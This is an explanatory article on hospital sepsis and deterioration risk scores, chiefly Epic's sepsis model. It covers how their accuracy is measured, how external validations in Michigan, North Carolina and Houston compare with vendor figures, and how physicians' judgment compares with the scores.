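# Hospital risk scores that clinicians outperformed: sepsis alerts and other deployed prediction models

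## How hospital risk alerts work and how their accuracy is measured

Hospital risk scores estimate how likely a patient is to have a particular bad event, such as sepsis, sudden deterioration on the ward, or a return to hospital soon after discharge. Software computes the score from the patient's electronic health record. When the score crosses a set level, the software alerts a doctor, nurse or other clinician, who decides whether to act. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems sells within its health record software. Epic released the first version (ESM v1) in 2018 and a rebuilt one (ESM v2) in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rebuilt version was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025. More than 100 health care organizations still used the original,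 although it had predicted sepsis poorly in several outside tests.

Clinicians sometimes disagree with a risk score, and a patient's treatment may depend on which is right. When is the clinician's judgment more accurate than the score?

### Sepsis and why hours matter

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guideline (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), puts the toll at about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. In septic shock, the most dangerous form, the circulation also fails. Clinicians take blood cultures to identify the organism, measure lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen) and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. They also give intravenous fluid to patients with low blood pressure.

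The evidence for treating sepsis quickly comes largely from New York State, which began requiring hospitals to follow sepsis protocols in 2013. Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017), in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, studied 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals there. Each extra hour before antibiotics was associated with 4 percent higher odds of dying in hospital. Yang, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Time to treatment and mortality for clinical sepsis subtypes*, found that this association varied by type of sepsis. They sorted 55,169 New York hospitalizations, 22 percent of which ended in death, into four types. For the deadliest type, the estimated risk of death was 24 percent when staff completed cultures, lactate and antibiotics within one hour, and 29 percent when they took six hours. For the mildest type, the same delay raised the estimated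 risk from 22 to 24 percent.

These findings are observational, and patients who wait longer for antibiotics may differ in other ways from those who get them quickly. Prescott and colleagues rate the evidence on timing as very low certainty. Two randomized trials found no link between earlier treatment and survival, but they enrolled mainly patients without shock, and the difference in timing between their groups was well under three hours. The guideline still calls for antibiotics within one hour when a patient has possible shock or probable sepsis. It allows up to three hours for possible sepsis without shock because some 10 to 30 percent of patients initially treated for sepsis turn out not to have a bacterial infection, and unnecessary antibiotics cause side effects and promote antibiotic resistance.

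No single test can confirm sepsis. Blood cultures are positive in only 10 to 20 percent of patients who have it, so clinicians have to weigh all the signs and test results together. Staff cannot reassess every patient on a ward every 15 minutes, but software that already holds the vital signs and laboratory results can easily recalculate each patient's risk that often. Prescott and colleagues strongly recommend that hospitals screen acutely ill, high-risk patients for sepsis. They make no recommendation on screening with artificial intelligence and ask for comparative studies.

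### From health record to alert

At a hospital that runs ESM v2, an emergency patient's health record includes the pulse, temperature and blood pressure that nurses enter, laboratory results, and doctors' orders for tests and drugs. Every 15 minutes, the model combines 66 features from the record into a new score between 0 and 100, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). It uses gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Early in a visit, the record may contain too little data. Scores from the first hour vary so much in patients without a complete blood count that Epic advises testers to discard them.

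Each health system chooses the score that sets off an alert, though Epic suggested 25 as a starting point for evaluation. Wong and colleagues tested ESM v2 at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past patients. Catching 60 percent of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

Hospitals handle alerts differently. Some mute repeat alerts for several hours. Some send alerts to doctors, others to nurses. At two emergency departments in San Diego, nurses received alerts from a model called COMPOSER, which Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) evaluated in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. Nurses could reply that treatment was already under way, that they would notify a physician immediately, or that they suspected no infection. In more than half of the replies,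 nurses said they would notify a physician. They closed about 6 percent of the alerts without replying.

An override is a clinician's decision to act against what the score or alert indicates. Replying "no infection suspected" to an alert is an override, and so is treating a patient whose score is low. Boussina and colleagues fitted a regression to data on patients who did have sepsis. It predicted that an 80-year-old man with a typical set of other illnesses would receive antibiotics 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse suspected no infection, and 7.7 hours after arrival if she notified a physician. The reply may not have caused the whole difference, because patients with vague symptoms are likely to wait longer with or without an alert.

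### Bedside scores and trained models

Long before hospitals bought software to calculate risk scores, clinicians added them up by hand. These older scores are short, simple and public. *The Central Role of the Inflammatory Response* traces SIRS to a 1992 conference that first defined sepsis, and qSOFA to the 2016 consensus behind the current definition, Sepsis-3. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* describes SOFA, the longest of these scores, which dates from 1996 and requires blood tests.

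| Score | What it adds up |
|---|---|
| SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome) | Abnormal temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white cell count; two or more make a positive screen |
| SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) | 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys |
| qSOFA (quick SOFA) | Altered mental state, systolic blood pressure of 100 mm Hg or less, and 22 or more breaths a minute |
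| MEWS (Modified Early Warning Score) | Points for heart rate, breathing rate, systolic blood pressure, temperature and alertness |
| NEWS and NEWS2 (National Early Warning Score) | Points for much the same signs as MEWS, plus blood oxygen and any need for extra oxygen |

These scores differ a lot in the share of sepsis patients they identify. Prescott and colleagues cite a comparison using 221,429 ambulance records in which NEWS2 identified 73 percent of the patients with sepsis and qSOFA only 23 percent. They therefore advise hospitals not to use qSOFA as their only screening tool.

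Experts chose the points in a score like NEWS2, whereas an algorithm sets the weights in a trained model by fitting them to the records of past patients. A trained model can use dozens of inputs at once. Many of these models are proprietary. Epic sells a second one, the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk that a patient will need intensive care or die. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports that Epic has not published the index's structure, inputs or training procedure. A hospital has to test such a product to find out how good it is.

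### The measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a score flags. The 73 percent for NEWS2 is a sensitivity. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the score leaves unflagged. Both depend on the threshold, because lowering it flags more true cases but also more non-cases.

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) used it in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* to compare how well six scores predicted death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, across 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. A trained model called eCART had the highest AUROC, at 0.895. NEWS,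 which a nurse can add up on paper, reached 0.829, about the same as the proprietary Rothman Index (0.828) and higher than the Epic Deterioration Index (0.808). Edelson is affiliated with AgileMD, the company that markets eCART, which calls for some caution about eCART's result but does not explain why NEWS did as well as or better than the other two products.

For the clinician who receives an alert, the AUROC leaves out the most useful number. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the outcome. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of all scored patients who have or develop the outcome:

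PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In the ambulance study, NEWS2 had a sensitivity of 73.1 percent, a specificity of 81.6 percent and a PPV of 6.5 percent. Those figures imply that about 1.7 percent of the patients had sepsis. Out of 10,000 such patients, 172 would have sepsis, and NEWS2 would flag 126 of them. It would also flag 18.4 percent of the 9,828 without sepsis, or about 1,808 people. False alerts far outnumber true ones because so few of the patients have sepsis. If half of them had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 80 percent.

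When an outcome is rare, a small loss of specificity greatly lowers the PPV. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) consider a score with 99 percent sensitivity for an event that affects 2 percent of patients. If specificity falls from 99 to 96 percent, the PPV falls from about two in three to one in three. They also use two hypothetical scores to show how the AUROC can mislead a buyer. The first has an AUROC of 0.93 and the second 0.88. At workable thresholds, the first catches 85 percent of cases and the second 70 percent, but the first sends 16 alerts a day for every 100 patients, about one in nine of them correct, while the second sends six, about one in three of them correct. Staff using the first score would soon suffer from alarm fatigue, the habit of ignoring alerts because most are false.

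PPV can also be stated as a ratio, such as "one in nine." The number needed to evaluate is the number of flagged patients clinicians must assess to find one true case. It equals 1 divided by the PPV, so a PPV of 20 percent means five assessments per case. Romero-Brufau and colleagues note that a PPV below 50 percent would generally be unacceptable in an ordinary diagnostic test. A lower PPV can be acceptable for an early warning, as long as a false alert requires only a brief look at the patient and a missed case may be fatal.

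Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives each patient in a large group a 20 percent risk, about 20 percent of them will have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Some scores are not probabilities at all. Tuttle and colleagues point out that a higher ESM v2 score means higher risk but does not give an absolute probability, so a clinician who read a score of 40 as a 40 percent chance of sepsis would be mistaken.

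Lead time is the interval between the alert and the event, and an alert with no lead time is of little use. At the stricter of the two thresholds that Edelson and colleagues examined, the median lead time was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS, 1 for the Epic Deterioration Index and 0 for the Rothman Index. Events that a score never flagged counted as zero.

### Labels, recognition and validation

All of these measures require knowing which patients had the outcome. The recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict or tested against is called the label. For sepsis, researchers have to construct the label from health records. Wong and colleagues, like most researchers, did this using the Sepsis-3 definition. They counted a patient as having a suspected infection if clinicians had ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and given at least two doses of antibiotics. They counted the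 patient as septic if the SOFA score also rose by two or more points around that time. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated is therefore not counted as a case, a limitation that Wong and colleagues acknowledge. This means the label depends on clinicians' judgment, even though it is used to compare the score with that judgment. Clinicians' judgment can also enter the model through inputs that already reveal their suspicion, a problem known as label leakage.

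An alert that precedes the official onset of sepsis may still come after a doctor has noticed the problem. Researchers therefore try to date clinical recognition, the moment when clinicians first act on a suspicion. Wong and colleagues used the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as that moment. At Oregon Health & Science University, the median lead time of ESM v2 was 10.3 hours before the onset of sepsis and 3.4 hours before recognition.

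A model's measured accuracy also depends on whose patients it is tested on. Internal validation uses patients from the same source as those used to build the model, usually a portion that the developers set aside. External validation uses patients from another place or period. For *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin tested a model trained on American intensive care records. Its AUROC was 0.84 on American patients held back from training and 0.67 on 40,132 admissions in Berlin. Part of the drop may come from how sepsis was labeled, because the Berlin records contained no culture data and the team had to infer infection from at least three days of antibiotics. A hospital that relies on a vendor's internal validation when it buys a score risks a similar drop in accuracy, and Wong and colleagues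 report that health systems commonly install these tools without validating them on their own patients. Whether testers count one result per hospital visit or one per score issued can also change how accurate the same model appears.

### What it takes to show that a clinician knew better

When an outcome is rare, counting how often overrides turn out to be correct is nearly useless on its own, because most alerts are false. When Tuttle and colleagues tested ESM v2 at three Massachusetts hospitals, its PPV was 14.5 percent, or about six false alerts for every true one. A clinician who dismissed every alert without looking at the patient would have been right about six times out of seven, but would also have dismissed the alerts for every patient with sepsis whom the model had correctly flagged.

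A fair comparison must test the clinician and the score on the same patients at the same moment, and count each one's missed cases and false alarms. Ideally, the label recording whether a patient had sepsis would be independent of both, but the usual definition of sepsis makes this hard to arrange. The clinician may have noticed things that nobody entered in the record, such as a patient's color or a daughter's remark that he is not himself, while the score may have detected a slow drift in laboratory values that a busy doctor overlooked. Whether a clinician's override deserves trust depends on how much the clinician knows that isn't in the record, and on how much the score detects in the record that clinicians haven't already noticed.

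## Vendor claims compared with outside tests

ESM v1 found few patients with sepsis whom clinicians were not already treating. Hospitals had reason to expect more, because Epic had given them good accuracy figures. Outside researchers have since tested the model on hundreds of thousands of patients, and have also tested several other scores that vendors sell to hospitals.

### How Epic built the first version

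Epic developed ESM v1 from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organizations between 2013 and 2015, as Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues recount in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (2023). The model is a penalized logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

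Each x is an input, such as the patient's heart rate, and each b is a weight that the training procedure fits to past patients. The penalty keeps the weights small, so the model is less likely to learn quirks of the training records that won't recur elsewhere. The inputs to ESM v1 cover demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. They include orders for common types of antibiotics, which clinicians place when they already suspect an infection.

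Epic labeled an encounter as sepsis in the training data if it carried a diagnosis code for sepsis. The model produced a new score every 15 minutes, and Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8. Epic's documentation listed an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

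### The Michigan test

Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at the University of Michigan's health system, which had a license for ESM v1. He had become curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools worked or performed, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. In 2021 he and his colleagues published a test of the model in JAMA Internal Medicine, covering 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019.

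The team's label combined two definitions of sepsis. The first used the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the second required a diagnosis code for sepsis plus two SIRS signs and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours. The team also removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

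Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 6.6 percent, and ESM v1 had an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it set off alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, of which 843 involved sepsis and 6,128 did not. It missed the other 1,709 hospitalizations with sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

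Sensitivity was 33 percent (843 of 2,552 patients with sepsis) and specificity was 83 percent. The positive predictive value was 12 percent, so clinicians would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The absence of an alert did little to rule out sepsis, since 5.4 percent of patients who never triggered one had it, compared with 6.6 percent of all patients.

These figures count each hospitalization once and count any alert before sepsis as correct, however early. But a patient's score can cross the threshold repeatedly. Healthcare Innovation reports that clinicians who reassessed a patient at every score above 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, would have made 109 assessments for each case they found.

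The model could have helped fewer patients than its 843 correct alerts suggest. The Michigan team counted antibiotics as timely if a patient received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterward. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics, which is one in every 38 patients with an alert, correct or false.

Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60 percent of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed, according to Healthcare Innovation, which leaves roughly 680 who got them late or not at all. Together with the 183, that makes about 870 septic patients for whom an earlier warning might have mattered most. ESM v1 flagged about a fifth of them, compared with nearly two-fifths of the septic patients whom clinicians treated on time. Any model would probably show some gap, since patients with faint signs are harder for everyone to spot, but it meant that the score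 missed a larger share of the patients for whom clinicians most needed help. The count of 183 may slightly understate the possible benefit, because an alert could also have sped up treatment for someone who got antibiotics two hours after onset.

### Epic's replies

Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning a hospital needs to do before turning the model on. It also said they had used a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to look at many patients, while attending physicians and nurses would want a higher threshold with fewer false alerts.

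This reply doesn't explain the model's poor performance. The threshold of 6 was within the range Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would then have missed more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. More importantly, no threshold could have raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.76.

Epic also pointed to the 183 patients who "otherwise might have been missed" without the model. That is a fair point, but whether it justifies the other 6,788 alerts depends on how long each assessment takes and how soon staff stop reading the alerts. The company cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which use of its system was associated with a 4 percent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. That association could reflect better sepsis care in general and doesn't show that the score ranked patients well.

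The disagreement over definitions is more substantial. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Epic had identified cases by billing code and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or lab work. According to the University of Michigan, Singh objected that Epic had trained the model to predict only the cases that clinicians had noticed, at the moment they noticed them. The two AUROCs therefore measure different things. Epic's documentation didn't give hospitals the measure they need when buying an early warning system, which is how well the model predicts sepsis as the Michigan team defined it.

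### Later tests of the same model

Two years later, ESM v1 appeared to do much better in North Carolina. Schertz and colleagues compared the model with three bedside scores, using 60,507 admissions to Wake Forest Baptist Health's five hospitals from June 2019 through December 2020. They defined sepsis by CDC criteria (at least four days of antibiotics, started around the time of a blood culture, plus organ dysfunction) and added a separate definition for COVID-19. By these definitions, 1,663 admissions involved sepsis.

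The researchers also measured how early each score reached its threshold, relative to a "time zero" 15 minutes before the first order for antimicrobial drugs or blood cultures. They chose this point because an antimicrobial order raises the ESM v1 score by an unknown amount, and the model updates every 15 minutes. The table shows ESM v1 at a threshold of 8. Its last three rows cover only the 1,324 sepsis admissions that met the CDC criteria.

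| | ESM v1 | SIRS | qSOFA | SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, whole stay | 85% | 95% | 83% | 97% |
| Specificity, whole stay | 73% | 42% | 69% | 43% |
| Septic patients flagged by time zero | 20% | 43% | 25% | 37% |
| Septic patients never flagged | 15% | 5% | 18% | 3% |
| Median time of flag, minutes after time zero | 68 | 7 | 74 | 28 |

ESM v1 does best on the first two rows, with the highest balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) at 0.79. But these rows count every alert during the stay, including those that came after clinicians had begun treatment. That probably explains much of the difference between the model's sensitivity of 85 percent here and 33 percent in Michigan. By time zero, the model had flagged only one septic patient in five. When it did flag one, the alert typically came more than an hour after the point at which a clinician was about to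 act. Schertz and colleagues call this the model's major flaw.

The comparison is a little unfair to ESM v1. SIRS and SOFA turned positive earlier, but they also turned positive in more than half of the patients without sepsis, and a score that flags most people will flag some of them early. Four of the five hospitals also ran a SIRS alert in their emergency departments, so some clinicians may have ordered cultures because SIRS had just turned positive, which would make SIRS appear to be ahead of them.

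The comparison with qSOFA avoids most of these difficulties because ESM v1 and qSOFA had similar specificity. ESM v1 was slightly more accurate over the whole stay, but qSOFA flagged slightly more septic patients by time zero. A proprietary model with many more inputs should clearly outperform a three-item score that the sepsis guideline advises hospitals not to rely on alone.

In Houston, Harris Health turned on ESM v1 in December 2022, the same year Epic released the rebuilt version. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to Harris Health's two county emergency departments during 2023, using the Sepsis-3 definition and Epic's recommended threshold of 6. Clinicians saw the alert in 7,183 visits. Of the 5,433 visits that involved sepsis at any point in the hospital stay, 2,253 had an alert and 3,180 did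 not.

The main result is a sensitivity of 14.7 percent and a PPV of 7.6 percent for sepsis within six hours of the alert. Sepsis began within that window in only 550 visits. The calculation counts the other 1,703 septic patients who had an alert as false alarms, which lowers the PPV, and leaves them out of the total number of sepsis cases, which raises the sensitivity. With all 5,433 cases in the denominator, sensitivity within six hours would be 10 percent. If an alert at any time counts as correct, sensitivity rises to about 41 percent and the PPV to 31 percent.

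Those more generous figures include many alerts that came too late. In half of the visits with both sepsis and an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero minutes. The alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it was, because clinicians who responded by ordering cultures and antibiotics would have helped the patient meet the definition of sepsis.

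Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated an alert that went off at random. It had almost the same specificity as ESM v1, about 95 percent, but a sensitivity of only 1.3 percent. ESM v1 caught more than ten times as many cases as the random alert, so their description of it as marginally better than chance seems too harsh. The score did contain information about who had sepsis, but its alerts mostly came too late or not at all.

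### Epic's other scores

Patel and colleagues pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's products, published by August 2025 and covering more than 2.3 million patients. They compared the pooled AUROC for each tool with the figure in Epic's documentation. The ranges in parentheses are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Epic tool | Studies | AUROC in outside tests | AUROC reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|---|
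| Deterioration Index | 7 | 0.79 (0.76–0.80) | 0.80 (0.75–0.84) |
| Sepsis model (ESM v1) | 3 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 3 | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) |
| Patient no-show | 2 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 0.77 |
| Death in intensive care | 1 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

For the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life tools, the pooled estimate fell below Epic's reported interval. The sepsis shortfall is the clearest of the three. None of the 11 sites in the three sepsis studies reached an AUROC of 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. The highest was 0.72, and nine hospitals in a single network ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The pooled sepsis estimate excludes the North Carolina and Houston studies because neither reported an AUROC.

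The readmission model fell only 0.03 short of Epic's reported AUROC, and much of that gap may be due to which patients researchers tested it on. Its worst result, 0.51, came from 467 people receiving intravenous antibiotics outside the hospital, who are quite unlike general inpatients. At three hospitals near Duke University, with more than 112,000 admissions among them, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.76. That is close to Epic's figure, though an AUROC of 0.73 is not impressive for a readmission score.

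The end-of-life index dropped much further, from 0.89 to 0.76. The choice of patients matters here too. Two of the three studies included only people with cancer, and the index's AUROCs in those studies were 0.71 and 0.73. Ranking patients is harder when all of them are seriously ill, because there are no easy comparisons between a sick person and a healthy one. In the third study, of 215,731 adults aged 65 or older, the index reached 0.82, still well below Epic's 0.89.

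The Deterioration Index and the intensive care mortality score came closest to the vendor's figures, although the mortality score has had only one outside test, on 63,775 patients at the Mayo Clinic. Even so, in the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, the simple bedside score NEWS ranked ward patients better than the Deterioration Index did. In the same hospitals, at the stricter of two thresholds, the index identified 24 percent of deteriorating patients, with a PPV of 14 percent. Its accuracy also varied, from 0.63 in one group of 500 COVID-19 patients to 0.85 at one Yale New Haven hospital.

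For every tool in the analysis with more than one study, at least 93 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences between sites or studies rather than chance. A pooled AUROC is therefore a poor guide to how a tool will perform at a particular hospital. Patel and colleagues add that researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results, in which case the pooled figures would be too high.

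According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and that some current ones let a hospital adapt the model to its own patients. That is true of the sepsis model. Its rebuilt version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 when Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems. Epic also said that the call for local validation matched its existing guidance to customers.

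### An opioid score and a pediatric sepsis model

A risk score can rank patients well but still miss nearly all of those it is meant to identify. Epic's Opioid Risk Score, introduced in 2019, estimates whether a primary care patient will be diagnosed with opioid use disorder or have an overdose within a year. *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (2026) tested the score on 704,764 patients in three health systems and found an AUROC of 0.815, which is higher than the pooled result for any of the five Epic tools with more than one outside study.

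Yet the score labeled only 0.4 percent of patients as high risk. It flagged 185 of the 2,362 people who later had a diagnosis or an overdose, a sensitivity of 7.8 percent. It also flagged about 2,480 other people, so its positive predictive value was 6.9 percent. The model was also badly calibrated and underestimated the risk of those who had the outcome.

The low PPV is less serious than it looks because only about one patient in 300 had the outcome, so a flagged patient was some 20 times as likely to have it as the average patient. Epic had designed the score expecting about one flagged patient in ten to have the outcome, according to Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*. Stephanie Hooker, a co-author of the test, thinks even that rate would mean too many false alarms for a busy clinician, but she worries more about the cases the score missed.

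The threshold was a large part of the problem here, unlike with ESM v1. An AUROC of 0.815 means a lower threshold would have caught many more of the 2,362, but with many more false alarms, which could do serious harm. Nicole Fitzgerald, a drug trends researcher at Columbia University, told Filter that a false positive could lead to stigma or to a patient being refused pain treatment. A false sepsis alert, by contrast, usually leads to a quick look at the patient, or at worst to unnecessary antibiotics.

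Fitzgerald also noted that Epic had trained the score on data from 2015 to 2018, and that the opioids in circulation and the way people use them have changed greatly since then. Hooker suspects the score would still be limited with newer data, because health records contain little about a person's social situation, which may predict addiction better than anything in the chart.

The problem extends beyond Epic's adult models. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examines a model that a large children's health system installed in two emergency departments. When a child's score crossed the threshold, an alert interrupted a nurse's work, and the clinicians then met for a short "sepsis huddle". When the researchers tested the model at the threshold the departments used and accounted for the timing of alerts, its accuracy fell substantially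 short of the vendor's figures. They attributed the gap to local workflows, documentation habits and patient populations.

Sepsis is so rare in children that even a good model would produce mostly false alarms. After the departments turned the alert on, 1,114 of 331,061 visits involved sepsis, or 0.34 percent. At that prevalence, a model with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity would have a PPV of about 6 percent. The departments nonetheless gave the first dose of fluid about 17 minutes sooner than before. The huddle may have contributed as much as the score, since a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

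### How scores spread without independent tests

Vendors' documentation left out much of what a hospital would need to judge a score before buying it. In March 2021, Lu, Callahan and colleagues reviewed the documents that Epic supplied for 12 of its most widely used models, including the sepsis model, in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*. All 12 gave an AUROC, but none gave a confidence interval or a calibration plot. Only four described an external validation. Five gave the sensitivity and one gave the specificity. A hospital needs both to work out the PPV for its own patients, because the illness may be more or less common among them than at the vendor's test sites. After discussions with Lu and colleagues, Epic added confidence intervals and an account of how its models handle missing data.

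Many hospitals that use predictive models have not tested them on their own patients. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). About 65 percent used predictive models, and 61 percent of those had checked the models' accuracy, using their own health system's data according to Healthcare Dive. Such checks were more common at hospitals that had built their own models than at those using a model from their record vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals were thus less likely to test the models they knew least about. Newer figures from ONC, the federal health technology office, show that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive models in 2024, and 71 percent of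 those said they had evaluated all or most of them for accuracy, up from 63 percent a year earlier. These figures are self-reported and don't show how rigorous the evaluations were. A hospital that tested only the AUROC against billing codes could have answered yes without learning whether the alerts came in time.

Regulators did not require an independent test either, at least for software that fell outside the legal definition of a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software that meets four criteria, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its reading of those criteria in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. According to National Law Review, the revision removed most of the language that automatically classified software for time-critical decisions as a device, but kept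 it in at least one place. Sepsis alerts appear to remain regulated. A summary by CITI Program, a training provider, lists them among the time-critical alarms that the FDA still treats as devices, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulation in the revision. A separate 2024 rule from the federal health department required developers of certified record software to give users the information they need to evaluate AI tools, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. That information helps hospitals that have the staff to run an evaluation, but small and rural hospitals often don't.

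## Whether clinicians were more accurate

A score can perform poorly without clinicians doing any better. When researchers tested ESM v1 in Michigan, North Carolina and Houston, they compared its alerts with a record of who had sepsis, but didn't ask the doctors and nurses which patients they suspected had it.

Researchers can measure clinicians' judgment directly by asking them for a judgment about each patient, such as the chance of sepsis, and checking it against the same outcome used to test the model. They can also measure it indirectly by searching patient records for signs that clinicians acted before the alert. Most of the evidence on proprietary alerts is indirect. In Michigan, for instance, all but 183 of the 843 septic patients whom ESM v1 flagged had received timely antibiotics.

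Indirect evidence can show that an alert added little to what clinicians already knew, but not how accurate the clinicians were, because it leaves out their false alarms. A doctor who ordered blood cultures for every patient with a fever would almost always act before the alert, but would also give many people unnecessary tests and antibiotics. The evidence also tends to omit patients whose sepsis nobody suspected.

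Direct comparisons are rare. The SGEM (2024), a podcast about the evidence behind emergency medicine, cites a review of studies of decision aids that one leading journal published between 1998 and 2015. Only 11 percent of those studies compared the aid with physicians' judgment. Physicians did better in 29 percent of the comparisons, and the aid did better in 10 percent (two studies). Most of the rest were ties or had mixed results.

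### Physicians' first impressions of sepsis

The best evidence in clinicians' favor comes from a teaching hospital in Minneapolis. In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis*, Knack, Scott and colleagues (2024) studied critically ill adults who went straight to the emergency department's four-bed resuscitation area, excluding those with an obvious problem such as an injury, a stroke or a cardiac arrest. ("Gestalt" is a doctor's overall impression of a patient.) Within 15 minutes of each patient's arrival, and again at about 60 minutes, an observer asked the physician to rate the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100. The study covered 2,484 encounters and 59 attending physicians. Of the patients, 275 (11 percent) left the hospital with a diagnosis of sepsis.

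At 15 minutes, the physicians' ratings had an AUROC of 0.90 (95 percent confidence interval 0.88 to 0.92). SIRS, qSOFA and SOFA each reached 0.67, and MEWS reached 0.66. The researchers also built a regression model from the hospital's own data using LASSO, a method that keeps only the most useful inputs. Its AUROC was 0.84 (0.82 to 0.87), and its confidence interval didn't overlap with the physicians'. Results at 60 minutes were similar.

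The bedside scores were at a disadvantage because the patients' records still contained so little data. At 15 minutes, only 7 percent of patients had enough data for a SIRS score and 2 percent for a full SOFA score, as the emergency physician Justin Morgenstern (2024) points out in *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis*. But missing data can't be the whole explanation, because every patient had enough data for qSOFA, and it did no better than the others. The physicians also outperformed the regression model, even though the researchers had trained it at the same hospital to predict the same outcome.

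*Factors and outcomes associated with under- and overdiagnosis of sepsis* (Pandey, Knack and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study of the same patients, reports that lactate results were back within 15 minutes for only about a fifth of the septic patients, and urine results for none. This casts doubt on the SGEM's suggestion that the physicians benefited from unusually fast laboratory results. The physicians must have relied mainly on what they could see, hear and measure at the bedside.

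Knack and colleagues did not test a proprietary alert. The physicians' 0.90 is not comparable to the 0.63 that ESM v1 scored in Michigan, because the Michigan figure covers whole hospital stays and a much broader group of patients. A model with as many inputs as ESM v2 might have come closer to the physicians than the local regression did, or it might have performed poorly with so little data in the record.

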